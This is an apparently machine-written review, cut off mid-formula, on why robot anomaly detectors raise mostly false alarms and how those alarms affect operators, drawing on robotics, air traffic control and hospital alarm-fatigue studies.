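This fleet has 10 failures and 500 benign anomalies a day, so at most 2% of an anomaly detector's alarms (10 of 510) can be real. Only a change in the robots or their surroundings can raise that limit. If the fleet had 10 benign anomalies a day instead of 500, half of a perfect detector's alarms would be real. The first step in deciding whether a better anomaly detector is worth buying is therefore to count the benign anomalies per failure.

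The detector in the bottom row of the table would do badly in a test of anomaly detection because it flags only 59 of the 510 anomalies, or 12%. The detector in the top row misses one failure every two days instead of one a day, but it gives operators about four times as many alarms. A team that chose between the two by their sensitivity to anomalies would pick the top-row detector and burden its operators more.

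Computer security has the same gap between what is unusual and what is harmful. Axelsson describes anomaly detection as treating everything unusual as suspect, in the hope that odd behaviour indicates, for example, a stolen password. All the anomaly-based detectors he compared had false-alarm rates at least ten times higher than would be acceptable at his imagined installation. He also suspected that a large US trial had overstated the performance of the detectors it tested, because the organisers varied the attacks between training and testing but kept the harmless traffic much the same. The trial therefore never tested the detectors on traffic that was new but benign. Engineers who test a robot monitor only on nominal runs and failures likewise leave out harmless anomalies.

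### Evidence from image classifiers

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, make this argument about monitors for neural networks. They define a model's scope as the set of inputs on which it is correct:

*D<sub>f</sub>* = {*x* : *f*(*x*) = Ω(*x*)}

where *f*(*x*) is the model's answer and Ω(*x*) is the true one. An ideal monitor would flag every input outside this set. An out-of-distribution detector instead flags unfamiliar inputs, including some that the model gets right, and passes familiar ones that it gets wrong. The scope also changes when engineers retrain or replace the model.

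One of their examples is a network that sorts small photographs into classes such as cats, trucks and ships. It is right about 93.7% of the original test images, and its accuracy falls as the researchers brighten them. Suppose that a camera delivers equal numbers of original and brightened images, and that a perfect detector flags exactly the brightened ones. The published accuracies then give these results:

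| Brightness factor | Network's accuracy on brightened images | Flags that mark a wrong answer | Wrong answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80.4% | 20% | 76% |
| 3 | 55.2% | 45% | 88% |
| 4 | 37.9% | 62% | 91% |

The detector is perfect in every row, so the differences come entirely from how well the network handles bright images. At a factor of 2, four flags in five are false alarms, and the detector still misses a quarter of the network's errors.

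Guérin and colleagues ran this kind of test on a larger scale. They combined three standard image sets with nine kinds of unfamiliar input each, including new classes of object, blurred or brightened pictures, and images altered to deceive the network. With two network designs, this made 54 cases. In each case, they used the known labels to simulate a perfect out-of-distribution detector and counted how many of the network's errors it caught. Even for new classes of object, the detector missed more than 7% of the errors in the median case, because the network also makes mistakes on familiar images. It missed more with altered images.

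Images from new classes caused no false alarms, but only because a network cannot correctly classify an image from a class it was not trained on. Blurred, brightened and deliberately altered images did cause false alarms, and Guérin and colleagues report an important drop in precision for them.

They also ranked six real monitors on two abilities, recognising unfamiliar images and recognising errors. The two rankings differed. For example, the monitor that caught the largest share of errors did not stand out in the test with unfamiliar images. A better score on unfamiliar data is therefore weak evidence of a better error detector.

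These experiments tested image classifiers, and a wrong label does not necessarily make a robot fail. The mixture of familiar and unfamiliar images was also artificial, so the percentages do not apply to a working robot. Researchers have since applied the same distinction to moving machines. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which covers camera-based aircraft landing, repeats the conclusion that unfamiliar data are at best a rough proxy for a model's errors.

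### The gap on real robots

*Predictive Red Teaming* (2025) measured the gap between anomalies and failures on robots. The researchers changed one feature of a scene at a time and took the first camera image from each of 20 or more runs. They predicted the robot's success rate as one minus the share of images that an anomaly detector flagged. This prediction would be exact if every flagged run failed and every other run succeeded. Its average error was 20 percentage points for one of the two policies tested and 21 for the other.

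The detector was still useful for comparing conditions. Its predicted success rates had rank correlations of 0.6 and 0.8 with the true rates, where 1 means that both rank the conditions in the same order. An anomaly rate can therefore help an engineer choose which conditions to test next, but it is a poor guide to whether a particular run will fail. The average errors do not separate false alarms from missed failures, and the sample was small, with about 20 images for each change.

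*PREFAIL* (Shangguan, Chitale and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger gap for a robot arm that carries objects on a flat tray at its top speed. The researchers trained a network to predict when an object would fall off, and compared it with ten versions of FAIL-Detect, which learns only from successful runs. All ten versions flagged every run, so their precision matched how often the object fell, about 38% in simulation and about 50% on the real arm. The new network had a precision of 99.5% in simulation and 94% on the real arm, and it still caught more than 98% of the failures.

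The comparison supports designing detectors to target failures, but it exaggerates the benefit. A version of FAIL-Detect that flags every success is probably miscalibrated, so these results do not represent how such a detector normally performs. The new network also learned from labelled failures.

### The same reading before both outcomes

Even a detector designed to predict failures can make errors when the same observation can precede either success or failure. Suppose that a gripper's force sensor gives the same reading whenever an object shifts slightly in the robot's grasp, and that the robot drops the object in 10 of 100 runs with that reading. A monitor that always raises an alarm on the reading gives 90 false alarms, while one that never does misses 10 failures.

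No threshold on the reading avoids this choice. All 100 cases have the same reading *x*, so any score the monitor computes from *x* is the same for all of them, and they all fall on the same side of the threshold. Raising an alarm at random in half the cases would catch about 5 failures and cause about 45 false alarms, so nine in ten alarms would still be false.

The same limit applies to readings that vary. The best a monitor can do with an observation *x* is compute P(failure | *x*), the probability of failure given that observation, and raise an alarm when it is high enough. The monitor's precision is the average of this probability over the cases it flags, so precision cannot exceed the highest probability that occurs. If no force reading makes a drop more than 10% likely, no alarm rule that uses only those readings can have a precision above 10% in the long run. More training data or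 a larger network can bring a monitor closer to this limit but cannot raise the limit.

An alarm with 10% precision raises nine false alarms for every failure it catches, so it is still worth having whenever missing one failure would do more harm than nine false alarms. This is easily true when a robot drops a glass vessel of acid, but probably not when it drops a sponge.

The anomaly scores of successful and failed runs often partly overlap. *SentryVLA* (2026) reports the highest anomaly score in each of 600 simulated runs, of which 341 succeeded and 259 failed. Very high scores were more common among the failures, so a monitor could flag the highest-scoring runs with some confidence, but many failed runs had scores in the same range as successful ones. Sagar and colleagues' small networks are an extreme case, as they flagged successes about as often as failures.

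### What waiting or another signal can add

The limit applies to a single observation, so a monitor can overcome it by using another observation that differs between the two outcomes. The simplest way to get one is to wait. Suppose the force returns to normal within three seconds in 80 of the 90 harmless cases, but never does so before a drop. A monitor that waits three seconds and alarms only if the force is still abnormal will raise 20 alarms, of which 10 are real. This increases its precision from 10% to 50% without missing any drops.

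Waiting three seconds before raising an alarm works only if the alarm is still useful by then. If four of the ten objects fall within that time, the alarm can prevent at most six drops. The delay that best separates harmless events from failures may therefore be too long for the operator or the robot to act in time.

Shangguan and colleagues measured this deadline for their tray. They replayed each failed run and used binary search to find the last moment at which an emergency stop still kept the object on the tray. On the real arm, they did this by physically repeating the motion. In simulation, the versions of FAIL-Detect raised their alarms after only 8 to 27% of the time available before the deadline. The new network used 92 to 96% of it, so its alarms were based on much more of the motion. They counted an alarm after the deadline as an error, even if the object did fall.

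Designers of intrusion detectors have considered waiting for the same reason. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as a compromise between acting on every signal, which is costly, and ignoring the signals, which makes the detector useless.

A second sensor can distinguish harmful anomalies from harmless ones without a delay. In the gripper example, suppose a camera detects the object tilting in 9 of the 10 cases that end in a drop and in 9 of the 90 harmless ones. If the monitor requires both signals, it raises 18 alarms, half of them real, and misses one failure. A second force sensor would usually add much less. It can help average out measurement noise, but if the grip force is the same before both outcomes, neither force sensor can distinguish them.

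Sometimes the data already contain the information needed to tell two outcomes apart, but the monitor fails to use it. Shangguan and colleagues' network receives camera images, the state of the arm, and a separate calculation of how the object moves relative to the tray. When they removed that calculation, precision in simulation fell from 99.5% to 81%, and the share of failures caught fell from 99.5% to 82%, even though the object's motion was still visible in the images. The outcomes overlapped in what the network had learned to extract, which engineers could fix without buying a sensor. This is worth testing for before concluding that two outcomes look the same in the data.

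When neither waiting nor another signal can tell the outcomes apart, a milder response can make false alarms less disruptive. Shangguan and colleagues also let the arm slow down as the predicted risk rose. Without the slowdown, one run would have taken 1.2 seconds, but the object fell after 0.86. With it, the arm finished the job in 1.3 seconds, whereas moving slowly from the start would have taken at least 1.8. If such a warning is false, the robot loses a fraction of a second and no operator has to look at a screen. This suits robots that can safely slow down, but a drone that needs speed to stay in the air may not be able to.

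### How far the claim holds

Improving specificity cannot remove alarms caused by benign anomalies if the detector's target is anomalies. If the target is failures, a benign anomaly is a case the monitor should leave unflagged, so a monitor with perfect specificity would never raise an alarm on one. The invented fleet would then send its operators alarms only for its ten real failures. But no detector can remove these alarms through better specificity while the available observations do not yet distinguish harmless anomalies from failures.

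Rolland and colleagues measured lower specificity once they counted benign anomalies as normal, because of the same difference in target. Gupta and colleagues hope for "better sensitivity and specificity", which is justified for detecting failures but mostly misplaced for detecting anomalies.

A detector that targets failures rather than anomalies can still raise mostly false alarms when failures are rare. On the real arm, about half of Shangguan and colleagues' runs failed. Their published precision and sensitivity imply that the network raised a false alarm in up to 6% of the successful runs. With the same error rates in the fleet of 10,000 runs a day, it would raise about 590 alarms a day, of which 1.7% would be real, no better than the ordinary anomaly detector in the table. The simulated results imply roughly one false alarm in 350 successful runs, which would give the fleet about 38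 alarms a day, a quarter of them real. However, that estimate appears to rest on a single false alarm in the test set.

Gupta and colleagues call it "impossible to know ahead of time" which faults are non-malicious, meaning harmless. They are probably right if they mean only that engineers cannot list them all in advance. But the tray experiment is a counterexample, at least for one narrow task, to the stronger claim that nobody can recognise a harmless fault before its outcome is known. The network in that experiment distinguished most harmless movements of the object from dangerous ones while there was still time to stop.

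Their own proposal to learn from dismissed alarms also requires the stronger version to be false. To suppress the next alarm, a model has to recognise a harmless fault before its outcome, using some feature the fault shares with earlier ones. The model does not need to be certain, since a reliable estimate that an event leads to failure one time in 10,000 would often be enough to keep the event off the operator's panel.

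A more practical obstacle is the shortage of failures to learn from. Shangguan and colleagues used 254 runs of the real arm, about half of them failures because they drove the arm at a speed that often made objects fall. The invented fleet would take nearly two weeks to produce as many failures. A single robot with the same failure rate, completing 200 runs a day, would take almost two years, and its software or job might change in that time.

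Some researchers deliberately design detectors to flag any significant deviation from nominal runs, not only known failures. *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies* (2025) argues that this is more pragmatic because engineers can hardly foresee every abnormal situation during training. In one of its examples, somebody blocks a robot's view as it reaches for a door handle. A detector trained only on past failures might not react to this if nobody had blocked the camera during training.

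*RoboVAD* supports this concern. It tested detectors, some of them trained on labelled failures, on videos of robot arms. In the hardest test, both the task and the kind of failure were new to the detectors. All of them scored below 70% on a measure of how well they ranked abnormal frames above normal ones, where guessing scores 50%. Several had done well on familiar tasks and failures.

*RoboVAD* shows that "failure" can be too broad a target for a detector. It labels events such as a failed grasp or a dropped cube, but the robot can pick the cube up again and complete its task. An alarm for the dropped cube would then match the label but still be a false alarm to an operator who cares only about the finished job. Even a detector that reproduced these labels perfectly could alert the operator to robots that were about to recover by themselves.

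## How false alarms change operators' trust and behaviour

An operator who has repeatedly checked robots and found them recovering by themselves may take longer to check the next one. Psychologists call this the *cry-wolf effect*. Gupta and colleagues infer that false alarms lower operators' trust in the robot. Experiments show that false alarms can change what operators do, but lost trust is only one possible reason. Results from studies of real workplaces differ on how much behaviour changes.

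### Compliance and reliance

*Compliance* is how readily an operator acts when a monitor sounds an alarm, and *reliance* is how readily the operator turns to other work while the monitor is silent. Someone who supervises ten warehouse robots shows high compliance by opening a robot's camera view within seconds of an alarm, and high reliance by writing a report between alarms without glancing at the robots.

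In papers from 2001 and 2004, Meyer argued that false alarms lower compliance because operators learn that an alarm can be wrong. Missed failures lower reliance because operators learn that failures can occur without an alarm, so they keep checking the robots and have less attention for other work. If compliance and reliance are fully independent, false alarms should affect only compliance and misses only reliance. Raising a monitor's threshold would then make operators respond faster to its alarms but do their other work less well.

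Researchers usually measure compliance by how quickly people respond to true alarms and how often they agree with them, and reliance by how well people do a second task while the alarm is silent.

Neither of these measures trust, which is an attitude that researchers usually assess with a questionnaire. An operator who distrusts an alarm may still answer it every time because checking takes only a second. A slow response doesn't necessarily show that trust has fallen either, since the operator may trust the alarm but be busy with three other robots that need help.

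### An experiment with a gauge and a joystick

*On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested the prediction on 32 students. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge on the same screen. The gauge was deliberately hard to read. Students had to combine a bar that showed thousands with a moving needle that showed hundreds, then check whether the total was within a stated range, such as 5,500 plus or minus 800. If it was not, the simulated system had failed and they had to press a key.

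After some practice, each student completed 80 trials of 30 seconds, and the system failed in half of them. One group had no monitor. The other three groups heard a synthetic voice when their monitor detected a failure. The researchers told each of these groups whether its monitor was perfect and, if not, which kind of error it made.

| Group | True alarms | False alarms | Missed failures | Response time after a true alarm | Detection score (*d′*) |
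|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | – | – | 0.91 s (no alarm) | 3.03 |
| Perfect monitor | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.41 s | 3.20 |
| Monitor with false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 1.69 s | 2.04 |
| Monitor with misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 0.37 s | 2.61 |

Students whose monitor gave false alarms were worse at telling failures from normal readings, and slower to detect failures, than students with no monitor. They still heeded the monitor, agreeing with 93% of its true alarms and 35% of its false ones. Dixon and colleagues conclude from the long response times that these students were checking the gauge before they pressed the key.

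Misses had no visible effect on compliance. When the miss-prone monitor did sound, students responded as fast as those with a perfect one.

False alarms lowered reliance as well as compliance, which the independent theory does not predict. The false-alarm-prone monitor never missed a failure, so its users could safely have ignored the gauge until the alarm sounded. To assess reliance, the researchers measured how far the joystick target strayed in the seconds before any alarm or failure. The average error was 243 with the false-alarm-prone monitor, 182 with the miss-prone one, 98 with the perfect one and 131 with no monitor, though the paper's text appears to have swapped the last two figures.

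The published statistics imply that false alarms had large effects, slowing responses by about 1.8 standard deviations and worsening tracking by about 1.9 compared with a perfect monitor. Each group had only eight students, so the true effects could be much smaller. The experiment shows that false alarms harmed the monitored task more than the other faulty monitor's errors did, but it doesn't show the same for tracking, where the difference between the two faulty monitors was not statistically significant.

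Dixon and colleagues offer three explanations for the loss of reliance. First, the alarms may have interrupted the false-alarm group more often, since it heard 72 alarms in 80 trials and the miss-prone group heard only 8. Second, false alarms are easier to notice than misses, so people may come to regard the whole monitor as faulty without distinguishing between the two kinds of error. Third, students may have looked at the gauge early to be ready for the next alarm. The researchers doubt this third explanation because early looks should have sped up the responses, which were slow.

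But looking early made sense in this experiment, because an alarm came in nine trials out of ten, always between 5 and 12 seconds after the start, and nearly half of these alarms were false. Tracking could therefore have suffered because students were preparing for an alarm, even if they fully trusted the monitor when it was silent. The needle kept moving, though, so an early reading might not have saved much time later. Dixon and colleagues describe their results as evidence about trust, but they did not ask the students how much they trusted the monitor.

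### The gunner who also ran a robot

Gupta and colleagues cite only one experiment as evidence for the loss of trust, which Chen and Terrence published in a journal in 2009. *The Effects of Imperfect Automation on Concurrent Performance* (Chen and Terrence, 2008), an earlier report for the US Army, describes the experiment in full.

Twenty-four students acted as tank gunners who also had to operate an unmanned ground vehicle. They searched the tank's surroundings for enemy soldiers, looked for other targets through the robot's camera, and answered a spoken question every 33 seconds. In one 15-minute scenario they only watched the robot's video, in another they supervised it as it drove itself, and in a third they steered it with a joystick.

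A belt of vibrating motors and an on-screen marker showed the direction of suspected enemies. For half the students, the alerts identified all ten enemies in each scenario but also gave eight false alarms. For the other half, the alerts gave no false alarms but missed eight of the ten enemies.

Averaged over the three scenarios, students found 66% of the enemies with false-alarm-prone alerts and 55% with miss-prone ones. They found about the same share of the robot's targets either way, 77% and 76%. The results also differed with the students' *attentional control*, which is how well a person can focus and switch attention, as measured by a questionnaire before the experiment. Those who rated themselves highly did worse with false-alarm-prone alerts, both as gunners and with the robot, while those who gave themselves low ratings did worse with miss-prone ones.

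Chen and Terrence suggest that people with low attentional control struggled to do several tasks at once and followed the alerts. This helped when the alerts covered every enemy, but led them to overlook the enemies that miss-prone alerts left out. People with high attentional control seem to have preferred their own judgement, so they gained less from alerts that covered every enemy. Lee and Moray had similarly found in an earlier experiment that operators tend to take manual control when they trust themselves more than the machine.

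After accounting for the other measured influences, the combination of alert type and attentional control explained about 32% of the remaining variation in the gunnery scores and 23% in the robot scores. But dividing 24 people by both factors leaves an average of only six per group. Chen and Terrence also report a significant effect of the same kind on how many civilians students spotted, but their statistic, *F*(1, 16) = 3.602, gives a *p*-value of about 0.08, above the usual limit of 0.05.

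Chen and Terrence measured trust with 12 questions adapted from an established scale. They used the answers only to compare people with high and low attentional control, and found no significant difference in trust. They did not report whether trust differed between students who had false alarms and those who had misses, and no group had fully reliable alerts or worked without alerts. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that false alarms lower trust, although it shows that they can change performance.

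Trust inferred from behaviour can also differ from the trust people report. Chen and Terrence infer from the students' behaviour that those with low attentional control trusted the alerts more, but the students' own answers did not show this.

### When more false alerts helped

Pilots in another experiment did better with more false alerts. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) tested 12 student pilots with one alert threshold and another 12 with a lower one. As a stand-in for flying, the pilots used a joystick to keep a cursor on target. They also watched a small map of nearby aircraft, where a new aircraft appeared every ten seconds, and had to click on any that would come within three miles of their own.

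Each run lasted about 14 minutes and contained 80 aircraft, about half of them on course to come too close. The alert made ten misses and ten false alerts at the higher threshold, and four misses and 16 false alerts at the lower one. The pilots with more false alerts were much better at telling dangerous aircraft from harmless ones, with a detection score of 3.38 against 1.89. Their tracking error was also 11% lower, which fits the prediction that people rely more on a monitor that misses less often.

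Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain the jump in accuracy. They suspect that the pilots who received more false alerts looked later, when the aircraft were closer and easier to judge. The improvement in tracking is also less certain than the paper suggests, because the reported *F* value of 3.24 for two groups of 12 people corresponds to a *p*-value of about 0.09, not 0.05.

Wickens and Colcombe write in their summary that more false alerts reduced compliance, but their results are mixed. With more false alerts, pilots took about one second longer to respond when tracking was easy, but no longer when it was hard. When only true alerts were counted, pilots with an ordinary on-off alert complied more at the lower threshold. Compliance with true alerts fell slightly only when the alerts were graded to show how certain each alert was.

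### Are false alarms worse than misses?

Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms are worse than misses, whereas Wickens and Colcombe recommend a threshold that favours false alarms over misses. In Dixon and colleagues' gauge experiment, 56% of the alarms were true, and the monitor gave a false alarm in 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. In Wickens and Colcombe's cockpit experiment, 72% of the on-off alerts were true even at the lower threshold. The pilots could also check alerts more easily, because they saw the aircraft on a map, while the students in the gauge experiment had to do mental arithmetic. False alarms may do serious harm only when they are frequent and hard to check, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to establish this.

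Wickens and Colcombe advise caution about extending their result to rare events, where well under half of alerts may be true. They expect the cry-wolf effect, which was minor in their experiment, to be stronger for such events.

A meta-analysis by Wickens and Dixon, which Chen and Terrence cite, estimated that a monitor becomes worse than none when its reliability, the share of cases in which it is right, falls below about 70%. Both faulty monitors in the gauge experiment were right in only 60% of cases, so poor results are unsurprising. But the 70% threshold is of little use for robots that rarely fail, because their monitors can be right in far more than 70% of cases even when nearly all the alarms are false.

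Laboratory experiments also compare equal numbers of false alarms and misses, which requires frequent failures. If a robot fails once in 1,000 runs, its monitor can miss only one failure but can raise 999 false alarms. An engineer choosing the alarm threshold for that robot may have to weigh one miss against dozens of false alarms. An experiment that compares 32 of each can't settle that choice, particularly when the penalty for a miss is a few points off a student's score rather than a broken machine.

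### Discounting a poor alarm

An operator who responds slowly to an unreliable alarm may simply be using time sensibly. Let *p* be the alarm's precision, *B* the benefit of responding promptly to a real failure, and *c* the cost of checking. Checking is worthwhile if *pB* > *c*, or

*p* > *c* / *B*

If checking a robot takes one minute and a prompt response to a real failure saves 30 minutes of repairs, checking alarms saves time overall only if more than about 3% of them are true. The near-perfect anomaly detectors in the fleet example had a precision of 2%, so an operator would be right to let their alarms wait. Better precision or a quicker way to check would change this calculation, but reassuring operators about the detector would not.

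*A Process Model of Trust in Automation* (Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton, 2014) reports an experiment in which participants lost little by checking an alarm. Sixty students earned 3 points a second by keeping the mouse on a moving drill. A tone sounded when a cart in a hidden window might be full. Students earned 100 points for dispatching a full cart but lost 50 for dispatching one that was not full, so it was worth looking first. Across four groups, the monitor's false-alarm rate ranged from 3% to 15% of the carts that were not full.

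The students answered about 97% of the tones, and neither this share nor their speed differed significantly between the groups. If a look took two seconds, it lost a student 6 points, so looking was worthwhile whenever more than 6% of the tones were true. Most tones were true in every group, so students had no reason to ignore them, whatever they thought of the monitor.

Zuniga and colleagues also wrote a program that learns from rewards. Each time a look revealed a full cart, the program became more likely to repeat whatever had led to the look, whether waiting for the tone or looking unprompted. It closely reproduced how often each group looked after a tone, although it has no variable representing trust. A match with four group averages is modest evidence, but it shows that such behaviour can be explained without reference to trust.

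People sometimes rely on alarms more than they should. Wickens and Colcombe cite earlier work in which people kept following a poor monitor even though ignoring it would have been better. The students in the gauge experiment accepted about a third of the false alarms even though the correct answer was on the screen.

Operators who sensibly discount a poor alarm should behave differently from those who have lost trust in the whole monitor. If the monitor never misses a failure, operators who only discount its alarms should still rely on its silence, and they should respond quickly again once the alarms improve. Operators who have lost trust may doubt the silence too, and may go on ignoring the monitor after engineers have repaired it. The poor tracking in the gauge experiment looks more like lost trust, unless the students were only preparing for the next alarm. Dixon and colleagues kept each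 monitor's reliability constant, so their experiment cannot show whether the students' behaviour would have recovered if the monitor had improved.

If operators have good reason to discount alarms, training them to respond to them faster would waste their time and might slow their response to other problems.

### Air traffic controllers

Air traffic controllers receive an automatic alert when two aircraft are on course to pass too close to each other. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) note in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* that, according to some accounts, aircraft collisions were partly due to the cry-wolf effect.

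*Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009) examined radar tracks around 497 alerts at five US control facilities to look for an effect of false alerts on controllers. For each alert, the researchers recorded whether it was true, whether an aircraft changed course, how long the controller took to respond, and whether the aircraft came too close. They found that 47% of the alerts were false. Facilities with more false alerts did not have more unanswered true alerts, slower responses or more aircraft that came too close. Controllers often acted before the alert sounded.

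This is good evidence that a high rate of false alerts need not make people ignore true ones. It does not rule out a smaller effect, because the comparison covered only five facilities and would not show whether false alerts slowed controllers equally at all of them.

Other estimates of false alerts in air traffic control are higher. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) estimated in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* that 62% of conflict alerts for aircraft flying between airports and 91% of low-altitude warnings were nuisances. They based these estimates partly on whether and when controllers responded. They might therefore have counted a true alert as a nuisance if a controller ignored it, so the estimates cannot show how often controllers ignore true alerts.

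*The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports that 313 of 315 conflict alerts in one West African system over 11 months were false. That is only about one alert a day, so an alarm can be wrong almost every time without interrupting anyone often, although controllers would have little reason to respond quickly to it. Controllers there also used several other tools to anticipate conflicts. The paper suggests that a cry-wolf effect is more likely where frequent false alerts sound the same as other alarms, because controllers might then disregard the other alarms too.

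### Nurses

Hospital studies have linked alarms that need no action to slower responses. For *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (2015), Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours and recorded 5,070 alarms. They called an alarm *actionable* if it was correct and the patient needed treatment or a consultation.

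Research on hospital alarms for children shows the same gap between anomalies and failures as in robots. On the general ward, 39% of the alarms about patients' vital signs were correct, but only 1% were actionable. In intensive care, 76% were correct and 13% were actionable. A child's heart rate can pass a limit without the child needing help, just as a robot's motor current can pass a limit without the robot failing.

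The researchers then measured how long nurses took to reach a patient after a potentially critical alarm when no clinician was in the room. They grouped these alarms by how many non-actionable alarms the same patient had triggered in the previous two hours.

| Earlier non-actionable alarms | Intensive care: half answered within | Intensive care: 90% answered within | Ward: half answered within | Ward: 90% answered within |
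|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 min | 18.6 min | 9.8 min | 25.0 min |
| 30–79 | 6.3 min | 22.5 min | 11.6 min | 44.6 min |
| 80 or more | 16.0 min | 32.0 min | 8.3 min | 63.8 min |

In intensive care, the median response time was ten times longer in the highest group than in the lowest. In a statistical model that smooths out some of the variation, it increased about threefold, from 2.8 to 8.5 minutes. On the ward, the median hardly changed, but the slowest responses became much slower, which suggests that nurses there still answered some alarms promptly and let others wait. The highest groups contain only 27 and 58 alarms, and the difference between the middle and highest groups was not statistically significant in either unit.

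Bonafide and colleagues describe the pattern as consistent with *alarm fatigue*, in which people become less responsive after many alarms, but they acknowledge other possible causes. They had too few nurses and patients to adjust for workload or for how ill the patients were, and a nurse on a busy shift might have both more alarms and less time to answer them. The study counted alarms from the same patient, so the pattern could also reflect nurses sensibly discounting alarms from one child's loose sensor while still trusting every other monitor, but the researchers did not ask about trust.

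A larger study at the same hospital supports the view that false alarms are only part of the explanation. Bonafide, Localio and Holmes (2017), in *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms*, followed 38 nurses. Only 50 of 11,745 alarms were actionable, and the adjusted median response time was 10.4 minutes, according to a Becker's Hospital Review news report. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) lists other influences on response times, including how ill the patient was, how many patients each nurse had, and how long the nurse had been working.

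Delays were much smaller in Swedish emergency departments. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 396,011 alarms from three hospitals over two months. Staff confirmed half of the most severe alarms within 11 seconds and half of the less severe ones within 132 seconds. Going by the published figures, 100 extra alarms an hour would add less than one second to the median confirmation time for the most severe alarms and about 21 seconds for the less severe ones.

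Severe alarms sound different from the other kind, which may help staff keep responding to them quickly. Some of the 20 staff interviewed said colleagues still reacted fast to severe alarms, while one nurse compared the constant alarms to the boy who cried wolf. The study does not show how many alarms were false, and staff can press a button to confirm an alarm without helping the patient.

### Why controllers and nurses may respond differently

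The most plausible explanation is that controllers can see why an alert sounded and many nurses cannot. A controller can already see both aircraft on the radar screen and can often tell at a glance whether they will pass safely. The alert adds little to what the controller knows, so a false one need not affect how the controller treats the next. In the 2015 hospital study, a nurse outside the room received a text message with only the room number and the word "monitor". The nurse had to walk to the room to find out whether the child was in danger or had kicked off a sensor.

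On this view, false alarms slow people down mainly when checking an alarm takes a lot of time or effort. The laboratory results fit this reasonably well. Students who only had to click to another window answered nearly every tone, while students who had to do arithmetic took four times as long to respond when their monitor gave false alarms.

The share of alarms that were true also differed, from about half for the controllers to 13% in intensive care and 1% on the ward. A quick response is justified in almost any setting when half of the alarms are true, but it may not be when only 1% are true and the nurse is treating another child. The aviation study compared whole facilities, whereas the hospital study compared periods with more and fewer alarms from the same patient, which makes short-term changes in behaviour easier to detect. None of these studies varied one factor while holding the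 others constant, so they cannot show which factor matters most.

An operator who receives only the words "anomaly detected" from a distant robot is in much the same position as the nurse in the corridor. If the alarm comes with the camera image and the reading that triggered it, the operator can dismiss an alarm caused by a splashed lidar in seconds. This extra information should make operators less inclined to delay their response to the next alarm, though it would not reduce the number of false alarms.

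### Recovering trust after a robot's mistake

Several recent studies have examined how people regain trust in a robot after the robot itself makes a mistake, such as a failed delivery. They are only indirect evidence about false alarms, which come from a monitor.

Apologies and explanations appear to restore trust only partly. *When Robots Say No* (2025) cites a review that found mixed results for apologies, denials, promises and explanations. It also cites an experiment by Esterwood and Robert in which none of the four fully restored trust. The robot in that experiment kept making mistakes, so trust may not have had time to recover before the next one. Operators who receive frequent false alarms are in a similar situation.

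*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) measured trust before and after a robot's success, a scripted failure, an apology and a short period of reflection. The apology made people feel better about the interaction but only partly restored their belief that the robot was reliable. Participants aged 18 to 24 reacted most strongly and soon lost the trust they had regained, while those aged 25 to 30 kept it longer. The researchers recommend that robots correct their mistakes as well as apologise for them.

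Successful performance seems to restore trust better than explanations or apologies. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) treats trust as either high or low and estimates the chance that it changes after each delivery. When trust was low, a successful delivery had a 21% chance of raising it. After a failed delivery, a long explanation had a 10% chance of raising it, and an apology with a promise had a 4% chance. If the 21% applies each time, about half of the people with low trust would return to high trust within three successful deliveries.

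When a robot is reliable, its operator has fewer chances to see that the monitor works. True alarms show this most clearly, but if the robot rarely fails, the operator may deal with dozens of false alarms before the next true one. The monitor is also right each time it stays silent when no alarm is needed, but the operator is unlikely to notice.

Restoring trust is not always desirable, however. In the delivery study, the most effective way to keep trust high after a failure was for the robot to deny responsibility, which led people to blame something else. If a monitor denied responsibility for its false alarms, operators might respond faster to later alarms, but those alarms would be no more likely to be true.

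## How alarms use up operators' time

Even an operator who trusts a monitor completely may answer its alarms late, because each one takes time and the next may arrive before the operator has finished. Handling the 579 daily alarms from the fleet with 10,000 runs a day would take 29 operator-hours at three minutes per alarm. How long an alarm waits depends on both the total workload and how unevenly the alarms arrive.

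### A queue with one operator

Alarms that wait for an operator form a queue. If an average of *λ* alarms arrive an hour and each takes the operator an average of *s* hours, the operator is busy for a share *ρ* = *λs* of the time.

In the simplest model of such a queue, alarms arrive at random and independently of one another. Handling times follow an exponential distribution, so most are short and a few are very long. If one operator takes the alarms in order of arrival, the average wait before the operator starts on an alarm is

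*W* = *ρs* / (1 − *ρ*)

The table applies this formula to an operator who needs three minutes per alarm on average.

| Alarms an hour | Share of time busy | Average wait | Alarms that wait more than 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 30% | 1.3 min | 3% |
| 10 | 50% | 3 min | 9% |
| 12 | 60% | 4.5 min | 16% |
| 15 | 75% | 9 min | 33% |
| 18 | 90% | 27 min | 64% |
| 19 | 95% | 57 min | 80% |

Going from 10 to 18 alarms an hour adds 80% to the operator's work but makes the wait nine times as long. Alarms arrive at random and sometimes cluster, and the operator can only clear the resulting backlog in spare time. At 18 alarms an hour, the operator has only six spare minutes an hour. At 20 or more, the operator has none, and the backlog grows for as long as the rate lasts.

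If only one of the 18 alarms is real, it also waits 27 minutes on average, because the operator cannot tell it from the false ones without looking. Filtering out six of the 17 false alarms, a third of all the alarms, would cut the average wait by five-sixths, to 4.5 minutes. For an operator with only six alarms an hour, removing a third of them would save about half a minute.

Real failures often take longer to deal with than false alarms, which makes the queue worse. For handling times *S* with any distribution, the average wait is

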